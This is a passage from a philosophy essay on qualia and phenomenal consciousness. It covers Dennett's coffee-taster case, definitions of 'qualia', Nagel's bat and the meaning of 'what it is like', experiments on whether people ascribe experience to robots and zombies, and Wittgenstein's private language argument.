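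Dennett also describes patients with brain damage. One saw colours normally on his right and only shades of grey on his left. Another could not name the colours he saw, yet he sorted and matched colours without error and was unaware that anything was wrong. Dennett reports that when he asked philosophers whether the second man had lost his colour qualia, they either disagreed confidently or did not know what to say. de Léon answers that everyday ideas grow out of normal life and should not be expected to cover such cases, just as the habits of shoppers on an ordinary Monday are no guide to a Monday when the store is on fire. This reply is reasonable for the patients but not for Chase, since going off a drink is part of normal life.

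### Mistaken introspection and evidence from the brain

A person can be wrong about whether she has a fever, even though fevers are real. *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* defends a minimal theory that treats qualia similarly. It holds that perception normally gives rise to particular, personal sensory qualities, but that people's judgments about how things seem to them may be mistaken. Premise 2 is compatible with this theory, because Chase can have a quale and be wrong about its history.

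Dennett replies that this gives up the fourth traditional property. If Chase needs blind tastings to find out whether his qualia have changed, he knows them in much the same way as he knows the temperature of the room, and most people thought they knew their qualia more directly than that.

de Léon tries to keep the closeness by confining it to the present. Chase may misremember the old taste, but he is directly aware of the taste in his mouth now, and he can't be mistaking it for some other taste that he is really having. Dennett asks what would follow from such knowledge. He recalls Wittgenstein's example of a man who says that he knows how tall he is and proves it by laying his hand on top of his head. The claim is safe because it says nothing.

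This seems too harsh. A taster with two cups in front of her can tell that they taste different, so she can probably sort further cups of the same two coffees. But the comparison requires her to remember the first cup for a few seconds, so her knowledge, though useful, is less direct than was traditionally supposed.

A patient who wants to know which operation she has had could also ask a neurologist, as de Léon suggests. Dennett grants that brain evidence may favour one extreme over the other, but denies that it could settle every case. He imagines that surgeons cross Chase's taste nerves so that sugar tastes salty to him. Chase gradually adapts until he again calls sugar sweet and no longer wants gravy on his ice cream. Scientists discover that the adjustment took place in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Dennett thinks that this finding fits two stories:

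- Sugar still gives Chase the salty quale, but his memories have changed to match, so he no longer notices anything odd.
- The comparison with memory happens before the quale arises, and its altered output gives him the old sweet quale again.

The scientists may know every step from tongue to speech and still not know at which step to place the quale. They can't ask Chase, because his opinion is what they set out to check. De Léon finds it very odd to suppose that a quale arises only after a comparison with memory. If he is right, the second story is ruled out and the scientists can decide from the evidence.

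Scientists might also find, over many experiments, that one stage of the brain's processing varies closely with what people say they taste, and decide to call its properties qualia. Dennett expects Chase to complain that they had changed the subject. He would be right if he meant something with all four traditional properties. But if he meant only whatever it is in him that makes coffee taste as it does, they may have discovered what he was talking about. Brain evidence could therefore settle whether "qualia" names anything definite, but only for people willing to let scientists complete the definition.

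### Milder definitions

Many philosophers say they never used "qualia" to mean something with these four properties. Sydney Shoemaker proposed in 1982 that qualia are the "qualitative or phenomenal" features of experiences that make them qualitatively similar to or different from each other. Coffee tastes more like dark chocolate than like milk, and qualia would be the features of those taste experiences that make this so.

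Dennett asks what "qualitatively" means here. Shoemaker contrasts qualitative likeness with likeness in what the experiences represent. He also rules out likeness in the brain processes behind them, because people cannot find it by introspection. Dennett then points out that some of his visual experiences are alike in making him think about going to bed. He can notice this by introspection, and it has nothing to do with what the experiences represent, yet few people would call it a quale. To exclude it, Shoemaker needs the word "phenomenal", which was among the words he was trying to explain. Shoemaker later wrote that he would reject the standard conception of qualia if it forced him to give up his own theory of likeness between experiences. De Léon fairly objects that disposing of one mild definition does not dispose of all of them. Dennett himself introduces qualia as "the ways things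 seem to us", and that phrase does not obviously imply any of the four properties.

The philosopher Keith Frankish tried to rule out every mild definition of "qualia" in *Quining Diet Qualia* (2012). He distinguished three notions. Classic qualia are intrinsic, ineffable and private. Diet qualia, which many physicalists prefer, are the subjective feel of an experience, with no commitment to those three properties. Zero qualia are whatever properties of an experience lead people to judge that it has classic qualia. Frankish is an illusionist and accepts only zero qualia.

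Frankish challenges defenders of diet qualia to say what a diet quale is, if it is neither a classic quale nor a zero quale. A defender may answer that an experience with diet qualia has a feel, whereas an experience could have zero qualia without feeling like anything. Frankish then asks what remains of this feel without anything intrinsic, ineffable or private. The defender may say that diet qualia only seem to have those properties. If "seem" means that people are disposed to judge that they do, diet qualia are just zero qualia. If it means something more, the defender still has to say what, and Frankish suspects that the only candidate is a classic quale.

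The challenge is hard to meet in words, but failing to meet it would not prove that the notion of qualia is empty. Suppose scientists learned to compare how coffee tastes to two people by examining their brains. Tastes would then no longer be private, but few people would conclude that they no longer tasted anything. Frankish could ask whether the scientists had really compared tastes, or only the brain processes that make people talk about tastes. A defender of qualia could reply by asking why those should be two different things.

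Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), takes up the challenge without trying to analyse the feel. His subject is phenomenal consciousness rather than qualia, but he thinks Frankish's dilemma applies to both. He rejects defining phenomenal consciousness by its parts, because the concept has no simpler ones; by its function, because researchers disagree about what consciousness does; and by near-synonyms such as "qualia", because they raise the same difficulties. He therefore defines it by examples, as one might teach the word "furniture" by pointing to tables and chairs and ruling out doors and vacuum cleaners.

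His positive examples include the sight of black print on a page, the tune of "Happy Birthday" sung in the head, sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fat in the gut, a standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45, and an image flashed and covered too quickly for anyone to see. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious thing that the first group has and the second lacks.

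Schwitzgebel acknowledges that his definition by example could fail. A child who learns "rectangle" from drawings on the left side of an envelope could in theory take it to mean "rectangular thing on the left", and the method relies on children not doing so. Similarly, his examples must share one obvious feature that people pick up on. They must also have something important in common, and the ordinary concept must not be empty or broken. He thinks all these conditions are met. He does not assume that experiences are ineffable, intrinsic, private or directly apprehended, and his best guess is that none of these properties is true of all experiences.

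Schwitzgebel adds that a good definition should let people wonder, at least briefly, how consciousness relates to physical processes. For example, someone may wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the horizontal axis until she rewrites it as (x − 1)² + 1 and sees that it never falls below 1. Zero qualia fail this test, he argues, because they tie consciousness by definition to a disposition to make judgments. He considers it sensible to wonder whether a snail feels a touch on its eyestalk, even though the snail presumably makes no judgments about its experiences.

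Frankish replied that Schwitzgebel had defined something useful but had not met the challenge. Believers in felt qualities and illusionists can both accept that the examples have something in common and still disagree about what it is. This seems right, and Schwitzgebel meant his definition to leave such questions for later inquiry.

In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) argues that four realist pictures of phenomenal consciousness are all incoherent. According to Shabasson, most philosophers think that phenomenal consciousness combines a state that feels like something with the person's awareness of that state. Schwitzgebel's definition by examples does not assume that consciousness has these two parts, because he deliberately leaves open whether conscious people are always aware of being conscious.

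Schwitzgebel's definition confirms that Chase has an experience when he drinks coffee, which he never doubted, but it gives him no way to separate the taste from his dislike of it and check whether the taste has stayed the same. People can know that they are talking about something when they talk about experience without having a notion of qualia as separate items that persist or change on their own. The definition also does not imply that experience is indescribable, so anyone who thinks so needs a further argument.

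### Saying nothing about qualia

The philosopher Pete Mandik thinks both sides should drop the word "qualia". Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, observes that philosophers explain "qualia" by "phenomenal properties", "phenomenal" by "qualitative", and "qualitative" by "what-it's-like-ness", and that none of these terms has an explicit definition. Because the explanations are circular, someone who does not already understand one of the terms can learn very little from them.

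Mandik raises this objection against illusionists as well as believers. Believers can tell people to look inward and notice properties "like that", though for all anyone knows, different believers are noticing different things. Illusionists can't do this, because they think there are no such properties to notice. If they say people mistakenly represent their experiences as having phenomenal properties, they need to say what those people are representing, as one can say that a picture represents a cow and not a horse. Mandik also doubts that the mistake is common enough to count as an illusion. Almost anyone who looks at the Müller-Lyer figure sees two equal lines as unequal, but few people who look at a green wall find anything magical in their experience of green. He answers "No comment" when asked whether qualia exist, and calls his position qualia quietism.

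*Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns* answers that the everyday word "quality" can replace "qualia", since ordinary dictionary definitions of it do not seem to involve any deep metaphysics. But "quality" covers too much, since a cup's weight and price are both among its qualities. Mandik makes a similar point about "qualitative", which philosophers use for some special kind of property rather than for properties in general.

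Schwitzgebel's examples do better, because a person can understand them without knowing any of the technical terms. But they are examples of experience, and Mandik accepts talk of experience as long as people explain the word in terms of what experiences do. He objects to the extra vocabulary. "What it's like" is the one phrase in the circle that people also use outside philosophy, but Mandik doubts that it can supply the missing meaning. Pop stars who sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love give little sign of attributing a special kind of property to their experiences.

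## What "what it is like" means

In Mandik's example, pop stars sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love, and listeners understand them well enough. But many philosophers use the phrase "what it's like" more technically, to define phenomenal consciousness. When they say that words cannot convey the taste of coffee, they usually mean that words cannot convey what it is like to taste it. If the phrase has no clear meaning as they use it, their claim has no clear meaning either.

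### Nagel's bat

Nagel held that a creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. He added that it must be something it is like *for* the creature. In a footnote he warned that the English expression "what it is like" is misleading, because he meant "how it is for the subject himself", not what an experience resembles.

Nagel used the phrase "what it is like" to identify what a theory of the mind has to explain. Many philosophers of the time analysed mental states by their causes and effects. Pain, for instance, would be whatever state results from injury and makes people groan and pull away. Nagel objected that a robot could have states with these causes and effects, and behave like a person, yet experience nothing. He allowed that such a robot might be impossible, but thought nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience.

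Nagel chose bats because most people believe they have experiences, although they perceive the world very differently from humans. Most bats rely on sonar, shrieking and using the echoes to detect the distance, size, shape, movement and texture of things around them. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects by mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel said this told him only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat, when he wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat.

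People can describe a bat's experiences in general terms, calling sonar a kind of three-dimensional forward perception and supposing that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. Nagel thought that these experiences also have a specific character that such descriptions leave out. In reply to anyone who doubted this, he imagined Martians trying to understand human beings. They might find only a few general terms that apply to us, such as "perception", and conclude that there is nothing more precise that it is like to be human, which we know is false.

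Nagel's claim that some facts lie beyond human language rests on an argument of roughly this form:

1. There is something specific that it is like to be a bat.
2. To form a conception of it, a thinker must take up the bat's point of view.
3. Human beings cannot take up that point of view.
4. Therefore there are facts about bats that human beings cannot conceive of, and so cannot state.

Nagel qualified the third premise. He thought that people who can roughly take up a point of view can form a rough conception of the experience. For example, some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. Humans could then state some of the facts about what it is like to be a bat, though perhaps not the details. Even without this qualification, the argument would not establish strong ineffability,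 because intelligent bats would share the point of view and the argument does not rule out their having words for what they share.

Nagel concluded that we do not yet understand how physicalism could be true, not that it is false. He observed that science usually progresses by relying less on any particular point of view. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical discharge, because lightning is more than the way it looks to people. But an account of experience has to explain how things are for the subject, so a more detached description seems to move away from what needs explaining. Nagel compared our position to that of an early Greek philosopher told that matter is energy, who could not have understood the statement. We might still have evidence for physicalism. A person who locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later has reason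 to think that one became the other, even if he has never heard of metamorphosis.

Nagel ended with an often forgotten proposal to develop new concepts for describing experiences to beings who cannot have them, such as concepts that would explain seeing to a person blind from birth. He expected these concepts to capture some of the structure of experience but leave something out. He therefore thought that we could eventually describe experience much better than present language allows.

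### Hacker's objections

Nagel wrote that people lack the vocabulary to describe adequately what it is like to be human. In *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?*, Hacker remarks that Nagel never says what it is like to have even one experience. Someone who believes in ineffability would expect this omission, but Hacker thinks it happens because the question of what an experience is like is faulty.

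Hacker's first complaint concerns grammar. Suppose someone asks Ann what it was like to hear *Tosca*, and she says that it was wonderful. She was asked for her attitude, and her answer drops the word "like", since hearing the opera was wonderful, not *like* wonderful. A comparison keeps the word. If hearing *Tosca* is like hearing *La Bohème*, then there is something that hearing *Tosca* is like, namely hearing *La Bohème*. According to Hacker, "There is something it is like for Ann to hear *Tosca*" mixes the request for an attitude with the comparison, and the result is not a proper sentence of either kind.

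Liu (2023), in *X-Phi and the challenge from ad hoc concepts*, gives reasons to doubt that only these two uses exist. People who ask "What is Shanghai like?" want to hear about its characteristics, such as being modern and busy. They are not asking which city it resembles, and they need not be asking whether the speaker enjoyed it. But Liu's search of a large collection of American English partly supports Hacker. She found 934 examples of "what it is like" and only eight of "there is something it is like", all in philosophical texts about consciousness. The philosophers' sentence is odd English, but a reader can still understand it as a clumsy way of saying that hearing *Tosca* is a certain way for Ann.

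Hacker also argues that most experiences prompt no attitude. A woman who sees a lamp post and then a postbox has two different experiences, but she finds neither pleasant, dull or exciting. She may also find the smell of roses and the smell of lilac equally delightful. Her attitudes therefore cannot be what distinguishes one experience from another. Hacker says that experiences of seeing and smelling differ in what the person sees or smells, and he counts a smell as an object of experience, not a quality of it.

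This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that each experience comes with its own feeling. It works less well against Nagel, who did not say that "how it is for the subject" meant the subject's attitude. If the woman takes off her glasses, she sees the same lamp post and may care about it just as little, but it now looks blurred to her. "Blurred" is an ordinary description of how well she sees, as Hacker can reply, but it also describes how seeing the lamp post is for her, without mentioning a new object or an attitude. This difference in her experience is also quite easy to put into words.

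Hacker's remaining objection is that the question "What is it like to be a bat?" lacks a contrast. "What is it like for a woman to be a soldier?" makes sense because men can be soldiers too, and because women can have other occupations. But only a bat can be a bat, and a bat cannot be anything else. Hacker concludes that adding "for a bat" to the question contributes nothing, and that the question is at most a request for a description of a bat's life. A well-informed zoologist could answer it without resembling a bat. He makes the same objection to the claim that we all know what it is like to be ourselves, since nobody else could be us.

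But Nagel added "for a bat" to contrast the bat's experience with that of a human who hangs upside down and eats insects. The contrast is easy to follow, even if the wording may be poor. A question can also be pointless and still have a meaning. For example, nobody needs to ask whether a triangle has three sides, but the question makes sense and the answer is yes.

Hacker adds that nobody can supply the missing description by pointing inward and saying "like this". His argument depends on whether a word can get its meaning from a private sensation.

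According to *'What it is Like' Talk is not Technical Talk* (Farrell, 2016), the philosopher Paul Snowdon thinks that philosophers who use the phrase say something either false or trivial. The sentence "There is something it is like to see a lamp post" might illustrate this. If it means that seeing a lamp post prompts an attitude, it is often false. If it means only that seeing a lamp post is some way or other, it is true but tells us nothing about consciousness, because being a brick is also some way or other.

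Greg Janzen replied to both critics that they were discussing everyday English, whereas philosophers use the phrase in a technical sense. This reply works only if such a sense exists and someone has explained it. Farrell notes that Janzen offers an explanation, but that most philosophers who appeal to a technical sense do not.

### One sentence about Vegemite

Several philosophers have tried to say what the phrase does mean. Their proposals are easiest to compare on a single sentence, "There is something it is like to taste Vegemite", about the salty yeast spread that Australians eat on toast. They disagree about when it is true:

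- On the resemblance account, it is true if tasting Vegemite resembles something.
- On the property account, it is true if tasting Vegemite has some property.
- On the affective account, it is true if tasting Vegemite affects the taster in some way.
- On the technical account, it is true if tasting Vegemite has the special feature that philosophers use the phrase to talk about, whatever the words mean in everyday English.

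The resemblance account takes "like" to mean "similar to", but David Lewis thought this missed the point. He complained that being told Vegemite tastes like Marmite didn't help him know what it's like to taste Vegemite, because he had never tasted Marmite either. D'Ambrosio and Stoljar point out in *Two Notions of Resemblance and the Semantics of 'What it's Like'* that Vegemite resembles other things too, but suggest that Lewis would have said the same about all of them.

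Farrell gives another reason to reject the view that "like" means "similar to" here. Philosophers say there is nothing it is like to be a zombie, an imaginary being that matches a person in every respect except that it has no experiences. On this view, their claim would be plainly false, since being a zombie would be very similar to being a person.

The property account fits the way people answer questions about what something is like. They say that San Francisco is dense, hilly and expensive, or that Vegemite is salty. But everything has properties, so this account makes it far too easy for there to be something it is like to be a brick.

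Daniel Stoljar proposed the affective account in 2016, on which "what it is like" concerns how an event affects someone. The person affected can be different from the person acting. If a woman is anxious whenever her friend Bill goes bungee jumping, someone can ask what it is like for her for Bill to jump, and the question is about how his jumping affects her. When someone tastes Vegemite, the taster is normally also the person affected. The effects need not be felt, since someone who asks what it will be like for Britain to leave the European Union may want to know about trade. But Stoljar thinks that in typical contexts hearers take the speaker to mean an effect on how somebody feels.

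Liu applies this account to seeing something red and adds a further restriction. By what it is like to see red, philosophers mean a felt effect without which the experience would not be an experience of seeing red. Seeing red might also make a person slightly angry, but that anger is not part of what they mean. In the Vegemite case, the restriction rules out a homesick Australian's sadness and keeps the taste.

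This is probably the clearest paraphrase of the philosophers' sentence. It relies on the word "felt", so it cannot teach the notion of experience to somebody who lacks it, and Mandik could say that it only makes his circle of definitions a little wider. But a definition can rely on words the reader already knows, as most dictionary entries do.

Lewis himself held the technical account. Farrell quotes him as saying that "what it's like" was ordinary enough but had "a special technical sense" when philosophers used it for qualia. In Lewis's example, someone drinking New Zealand beer can say what it's like to taste the beer by saying that it gives her a sweet taste. But if someone asks what it's like to have a sweet taste, she cannot give the same answer. Farrell finds it unclear how this supports Lewis's view. At most, it seems to show that such explanations stop at simple tastes, which could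 happen with ordinary words as well as technical ones.

D'Ambrosio and Stoljar argue that the first three accounts are not really in competition. Their argument depends on an ambiguity in sentences with verbs such as "resembles" and "seeks". On what they call the relational reading, "Alice resembles a member of the basketball team" means that there is a particular player she resembles. On the notional reading, it means only that she has properties characteristic of members of the team, which could be true even if the team no longer had any members. Similarly, a pony in a paper horn can resemble a unicorn although there are no unicorns.

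On the notional reading of the resemblance account, tasting Vegemite has some property characteristic of something. This is equivalent to the property account, because any property the experience has is characteristic of things that have it, and having a property characteristic of something means having a property. D'Ambrosio and Stoljar then restrict the resemblance to how the event affects the taster, just as John might resemble a pig in how he eats but not in how he looks. This restriction makes the resemblance account equivalent to the affective account.

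Lewis's complaint about Marmite is therefore an objection only to the relational reading. To refute the notional reading, he would have needed someone who knew every property of tasting Vegemite and still did not know what it was like, which D'Ambrosio and Stoljar say is clearly impossible. They are probably right, but their point is of little help to a hearer who has never tasted Vegemite. On their view, she would know what it is like if she knew all the properties, but it does not follow that anyone could teach her all of them in words.

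If the reconciliation succeeds, it also resolves Hacker's grammatical complaint, because the same "like" can be used to make a comparison and to ask for a characteristic. The charge of triviality remains, because being a brick also has properties, and rain affects a brick by making it wet. The sentence distinguishes conscious beings from bricks only if the context limits it to felt effects.

### Ordinary English or a technical term

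Farrell thinks "what it is like" is ordinary English. He breaks the technical account into three claims: the phrase contains technical terms, philosophers introduced them, and their special meaning lets philosophers use the phrase to talk about consciousness. He rejects the first two.

Farrell found that philosophers were using the phrase "what it is like" in the same way before Nagel, whom many writers credit with introducing it. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1926 that "we know what it is like to see a star", and in the 1940s Wittgenstein used similar words about seeing colours and feeling sorrow. None of them presented the phrase as a new term or explained what it meant. Nagel did introduce a term in his paper, "the subjective character of experience", and he explained it using "what it is like", as though readers already understood that phrase.

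People outside philosophy used the phrase even earlier. A writer in 1891 mentioned a man who did not know what it is like to be scorched by lightning but had suffered from unrequited longing. In a 1912 translation of Chekhov's play *The Sea-gull*, Nina asks a well-known author what it is like to be famous, and immediately adds, "What sensations does it give you?" A 1938 newspaper reported the regret of a blind man who had lost his sight too early to remember what it is like to see. Farrell concludes that these writers were talking about conscious states and meant the same thing by the phrase as philosophers do.

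Defenders of the technical account can read some of these examples without the philosophers' special notion. The man who has never encountered lightning may not know how dreadful it is, which concerns his attitude. The blind man may regret that he cannot call up images of seeing, which concerns his abilities. But Nina's question about sensations is hard to explain without that notion, and the more natural reading of the blind man's regret is that he misses an experience he once had.

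The defenders also argue from the disagreement among philosophers. They say the phrase's many everyday uses would explain why some philosophers mistake a technical phrase for ordinary English, but it is hard to see why anyone would mistake an ordinary phrase for a technical one. Farrell has a reasonable explanation for the second mistake. People suspect a hidden meaning because the literal reading in terms of similarity fails, and the phrase looks like Nagel's invention because it became common in academic writing only after his paper.

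Liu's view lies between the two. She says speakers often use a word to mean something other than its standard meaning, and rely on their hearers to work out what they mean. Someone who says the bathwater is boiling means only that it is very hot. A speaker can also narrow a word's meaning, and Liu thinks philosophers do this when they use "what it is like" only for felt effects that are essential to an experience. After enough repetition, the narrow meaning becomes standard among philosophers, although other people still have to work it out. This explains why the phrase can seem both familiar and peculiar. It also fits her word counts, since "what it is like" is common everywhere and "there is something it is like" occurs only in philosophy.

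Whether the phrase is technical matters because philosophers use it as a definition. If it is technical, its meaning is only as definite as philosophers have made it, and the definition is open to Mandik's complaint about circular explanations. Philosophers with different theories might also mean different things by the phrase, which Farrell notes would explain some stubborn disputes, such as whether there is something it is like to have a belief.

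If "what it is like" is ordinary English, its meaning comes from public use and philosophers have less to explain. But people use the phrase about trade after Brexit as well as toothache, so philosophers still have to say which effects they mean. They could do this with Schwitzgebel's examples of experience, and the phrase would then be a convenient way to refer to what the examples have in common.

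In ordinary use, the phrase "what it is like" does not suggest that the answer is beyond words. People ask what the food was like or what it was like to give birth, and they expect an answer. Anyone who claims that nobody can really answer such questions needs an argument that does not rest on the meaning of the phrase.

### Experiments with robots and zombies

Whether non-philosophers share the philosophers' notion is partly an experimental question. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) investigated whether people without philosophical training think about experience as philosophers do. They noted elsewhere that Ned Block had referred to "the common-sense conception of subjective experience" and that many others assumed there was one. If phenomenal consciousness is obvious to everyone, people should put seeing red and feeling pain in the same category,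 because philosophers treat both as standard examples of it.

Philosophers and non-philosophers read a short story about either a man or a simple robot. In some versions the character successfully handled a red object, and in others the character received an electric shock. The participants then rated whether the character saw red or felt pain, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). Both groups said that the man saw red and felt pain. The philosophers said that the robot did neither, while the non-philosophers tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain.

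Sytsma and Machery inferred that the philosophical concept of experience differs from the everyday one. They proposed that ordinary people link experience to valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a state is for whoever is in it. In a later chapter, *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma says he has come to doubt the proposal about valence, but he defends the claim that the two concepts differ.

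Critics suspected that the participants had no other way of saying that the robot registered the colour. Fiala, Arico and Nichols therefore let people tick any statements that seemed right to them, including "Jimmy detected green" and "Jimmy saw green". Only 7 of 25 people (28 per cent) ticked "saw" for Jimmy the robot, compared with 16 of 28 (57 per cent) for Timmy, a normal student. Sytsma points out that, oddly, only half of the participants agreed that Timmy had detected green, although he had just picked out a green box.

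When Sytsma repeated the study with 90 people and a blue box, 42 per cent ticked "saw blue" for the robot and 67.5 per cent for the student. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box", to match the other statements on the list, slightly more than half of those asked about the robot ticked it. The answers clearly depend on the wording, but many people were willing to say that a simple machine sees.

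Participants who said that the robot saw red may not have meant that it had an experience. A security guard can say that the camera sees the back door without supposing that the camera feels anything. This worry motivates *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma 2018). *No Problem* (Sytsma and Ozdemir 2019) extended the original study to more than one culture and tried to avoid the ambiguity by asking whether the robot "experienced red" and "experienced pain". Liu reports that the pattern was similar but weaker. She also objects that "experience" has the same ambiguity, since a robot that encounters a red box has in one sense experienced red.

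Sytsma and Fischer, in *'Experience', Ordinary and Philosophical*, provide independent evidence that "experience" is not mainly a word for mental states. They searched large collections of text and found that outside academic writing the word refers mostly to knowledge or its sources, as in "ten years' experience", and to public events. But people can have a concept without reserving a word for it, so this is only weak evidence that ordinary speakers lack the philosophers' concept of experience.

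One experiment tested Nagel's own wording. As Liu describes it, Fischer and Sytsma asked people how typical various features were of zombies, in the everyday sense of the walking dead. The scale again ran from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral:

| Statement about zombies | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| They have an inner mental life, including feelings and emotions | 2.41 |
| They are capable of having conscious experiences | 2.93 |
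| They are sentient and experience their surroundings and sensations | 3.06 |
| There is something it is like to be such a being | 3.61 |

On Nagel's reading, people who rejected the first three statements should have rejected the fourth too. Instead, 54.6 per cent gave it a neutral 4, far more than for any of the others. Fischer and Sytsma concluded that many of them had not understood the sentence as Nagel intended.

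Other researchers asked directly about the mind and the brain. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, found that ordinary people do have a concept of felt qualities but think of them as physical. According to Liu, most of Peressini's participants denied that a medical procedure could remove a person's inner experience while leaving the brain unaffected. In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021), Díaz likewise found little support for the idea that pain is more than brain activity. But he mentions an earlier study by Gottlieb and Lombrozo in which people were less confident that science would fully explain a phenomenon when it involved subjective experience. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, reports that, on the leading interpretation of this research, people without academic training do not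 notice the phenomenal side of consciousness.

Liu thinks this interpretation goes too far. If philosophers use the phrase in a narrowed sense, hearers need help to work out which sense that is. They may fail because they lack background knowledge, the speaker is unclear, there is too little context, or they have no chance to ask what the speaker means. A questionnaire rarely provides much context, and respondents can almost never ask questions about it. Someone who gives a neutral rating to "There is something it is like to be such a being" may only be unsure what it means. Liu says researchers should first introduce the concept properly and then check that people have understood it.

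Sytsma and Machery had anticipated something like this reply. In their experience, ordinary people either fail to understand the philosophers' concept or refuse to take it seriously, even after a long explanation. Liu answers that people often misunderstand such concepts and that this does not make the concepts illegitimate. An impression from conversation is also weak evidence, and better-designed studies could test it.

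People seem to understand the phrase when a story supplies the context. In *Who knows what Mary Knew?*, Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner gave members of the American public a version of Jackson's story about Mary, the colour scientist, and 82.1 per cent said she does not know what it is like to see red before she sees it. Liu thinks the story works so well because readers already know Mary has the physical information, so they look for another meaning of "what it is like". However, the figure shows only that people agree with the sentence, and they may not all have the same idea of what Mary is missing.

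Liu's defence creates a problem for philosophers who say that phenomenal consciousness is obvious to everyone before any theory. If people need a carefully constructed story to grasp the notion, they were not already using it. The notion could still refer to something real, just as the blind spot in each eye exists even though most people never notice it until somebody shows them how to find it.

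## Whether a word can get its meaning from a private sensation

A coffee drinker who has run out of descriptions can still sniff the cup and think, "It smells like *this*." If attending to the smell is enough to give "this" a meaning, she can name a quality that she can't describe and make claims about it, such as that nobody else will ever know what it is. Otherwise, she has not yet said which quality she is talking about, and her claims about it may be meaningless.

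Many philosophers have thought that a person can give a word its meaning just by attending to a sensation. Hacker, in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*, quotes Descartes's remark that it would be pointless to define white for a blind person, since to know what white is, one need only open one's eyes. Locke thought that people attach names to ideas in their minds and then use those ideas as patterns for sorting things. Hacker calls this private ostensive definition. An ostensive definition explains a word by pointing to an example, as when a parent points at a dog and says "dog". It is private if only the speaker can ever observe the example.

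In sections 243 to 315 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein attacked the idea that a word can get its meaning from a private sensation. Philosophers call this the private language argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, every reading of the argument is controversial, including the encyclopedia's own.

### What makes a language private

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, a private language is one whose words refer to what only the speaker can know, so that nobody else can understand it. A secret code does not qualify. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, gives the example of Samuel Pepys, who wrote parts of his diary in a code that other people eventually read. People who only talk to themselves do not have a private language either, since an explorer who watched them might learn to translate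 their speech.

Wittgenstein thought that ordinary words for sensations are not private. When a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him exclamations and later sentences. Wittgenstein wrote that "the verbal expression of pain replaces crying and does not describe it". Other people can understand the word because they can see when the child is hurt. Wittgenstein also recalled a man who struck himself on the chest and insisted that nobody else could have *this* pain. He answered that stressing "this" does not explain what would count as the same pain.

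Wittgenstein therefore had to imagine a sensation with no outward sign to arrive at a private language. Suppose a diarist writes "S" in her calendar on every day that she has this sensation. She cannot define "S" in other words, because anyone who knew those words could understand it. She can only concentrate on the sensation while she writes the sign, and hope to impress the connection on herself. Impressing it on herself has to mean that she will remember the connection correctly in future, but Wittgenstein found nothing that would make a later use of "S" correct or incorrect. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right", he wrote, and he concluded that we can't talk about "right" here.

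Wittgenstein compared the diarist's ceremony to a man's right hand giving his left hand money. One hand can write a deed of gift and the other a receipt, but nobody becomes richer.

### Unreliable memory or a missing standard

Many early readers thought the diarist's problem was her memory. She may mistake today's feeling for S and have no way to find out. Critics replied that people who use public words also rely on memory, so the argument would rule out every language. Defenders answered that other people can correct a mistake about a public object but not one about a private sensation.

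The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that Wittgenstein was writing about whether the diarist can remember what "S" means, which is different from whether she ever misapplies it. A birdwatcher can know what "kestrel" means and still mistake a distant pigeon for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia goes further and holds that the diarist has no meaning to remember, because nothing she did on the first day gave "S" a meaning.

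Suppose she writes "S" again on Tuesday. If she means by it "the kind of sensation I am having now", she cannot be wrong, so she has not made a judgment about Tuesday's sensation. If she means "the kind I named on Monday", she relies on having named a kind on Monday. A memory can be inaccurate, but it is only a memory if there was something to remember.

Read in this way, as an argument about standards of correctness, it runs roughly as follows:

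1. A sign has a meaning only if there is a difference between using it correctly and seeming to.
2. For there to be such a difference, something must settle what counts as the same sensation again.
3. Concentrating on a sensation while writing "S" does not settle this, and the diarist has nothing else that would.
4. Therefore "S" has no meaning, even for the diarist.

The third premise rests on the claim that pointing at a thing doesn't by itself settle what a word means. If a man holds up a pencil and says "This is tove", he might mean that it is a pencil, that it is yellow or that it is made of wood. His hearers can work out which if they know that he is teaching them colours. Wittgenstein called this background "stage-setting". The diarist's sensation also has several features, perhaps a place in the body, a strength and a burning quality, and she has not said which of them must recur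 for a later sensation to be S. She can't say that she is naming a kind of sensation, because "sensation" is a word of the common language. "Has" and "something" are too, so she can't even say that she has something. Wittgenstein remarked that a philosopher at this point would like just to make an inarticulate sound.

Law considers three versions of the argument and rejects them all. According to one, nobody can follow a rule without some way of checking that they are following it. Law's counterexample is a prisoner in solitary confinement who writes "!" in his diary on days when he sees a rat. After several weeks he wonders whether the mark stands for days with a rat or days without one. He has no written key and nobody to ask, but he will still be using the sign correctly if he keeps marking the days with rats. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, also thinks that languages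 that merely happen to be private count against the argument of section 258.

The prisoner's case shows that a sign can have a correct use that its user cannot check. But he already had the idea of a rat when he chose the mark, and rats come and go whatever he thinks, so his choice settled which days should get the mark. Law says that a person needs only to apply a sign reliably, in line with his original intention, but Wittgenstein questioned whether the diarist ever had a definite intention.

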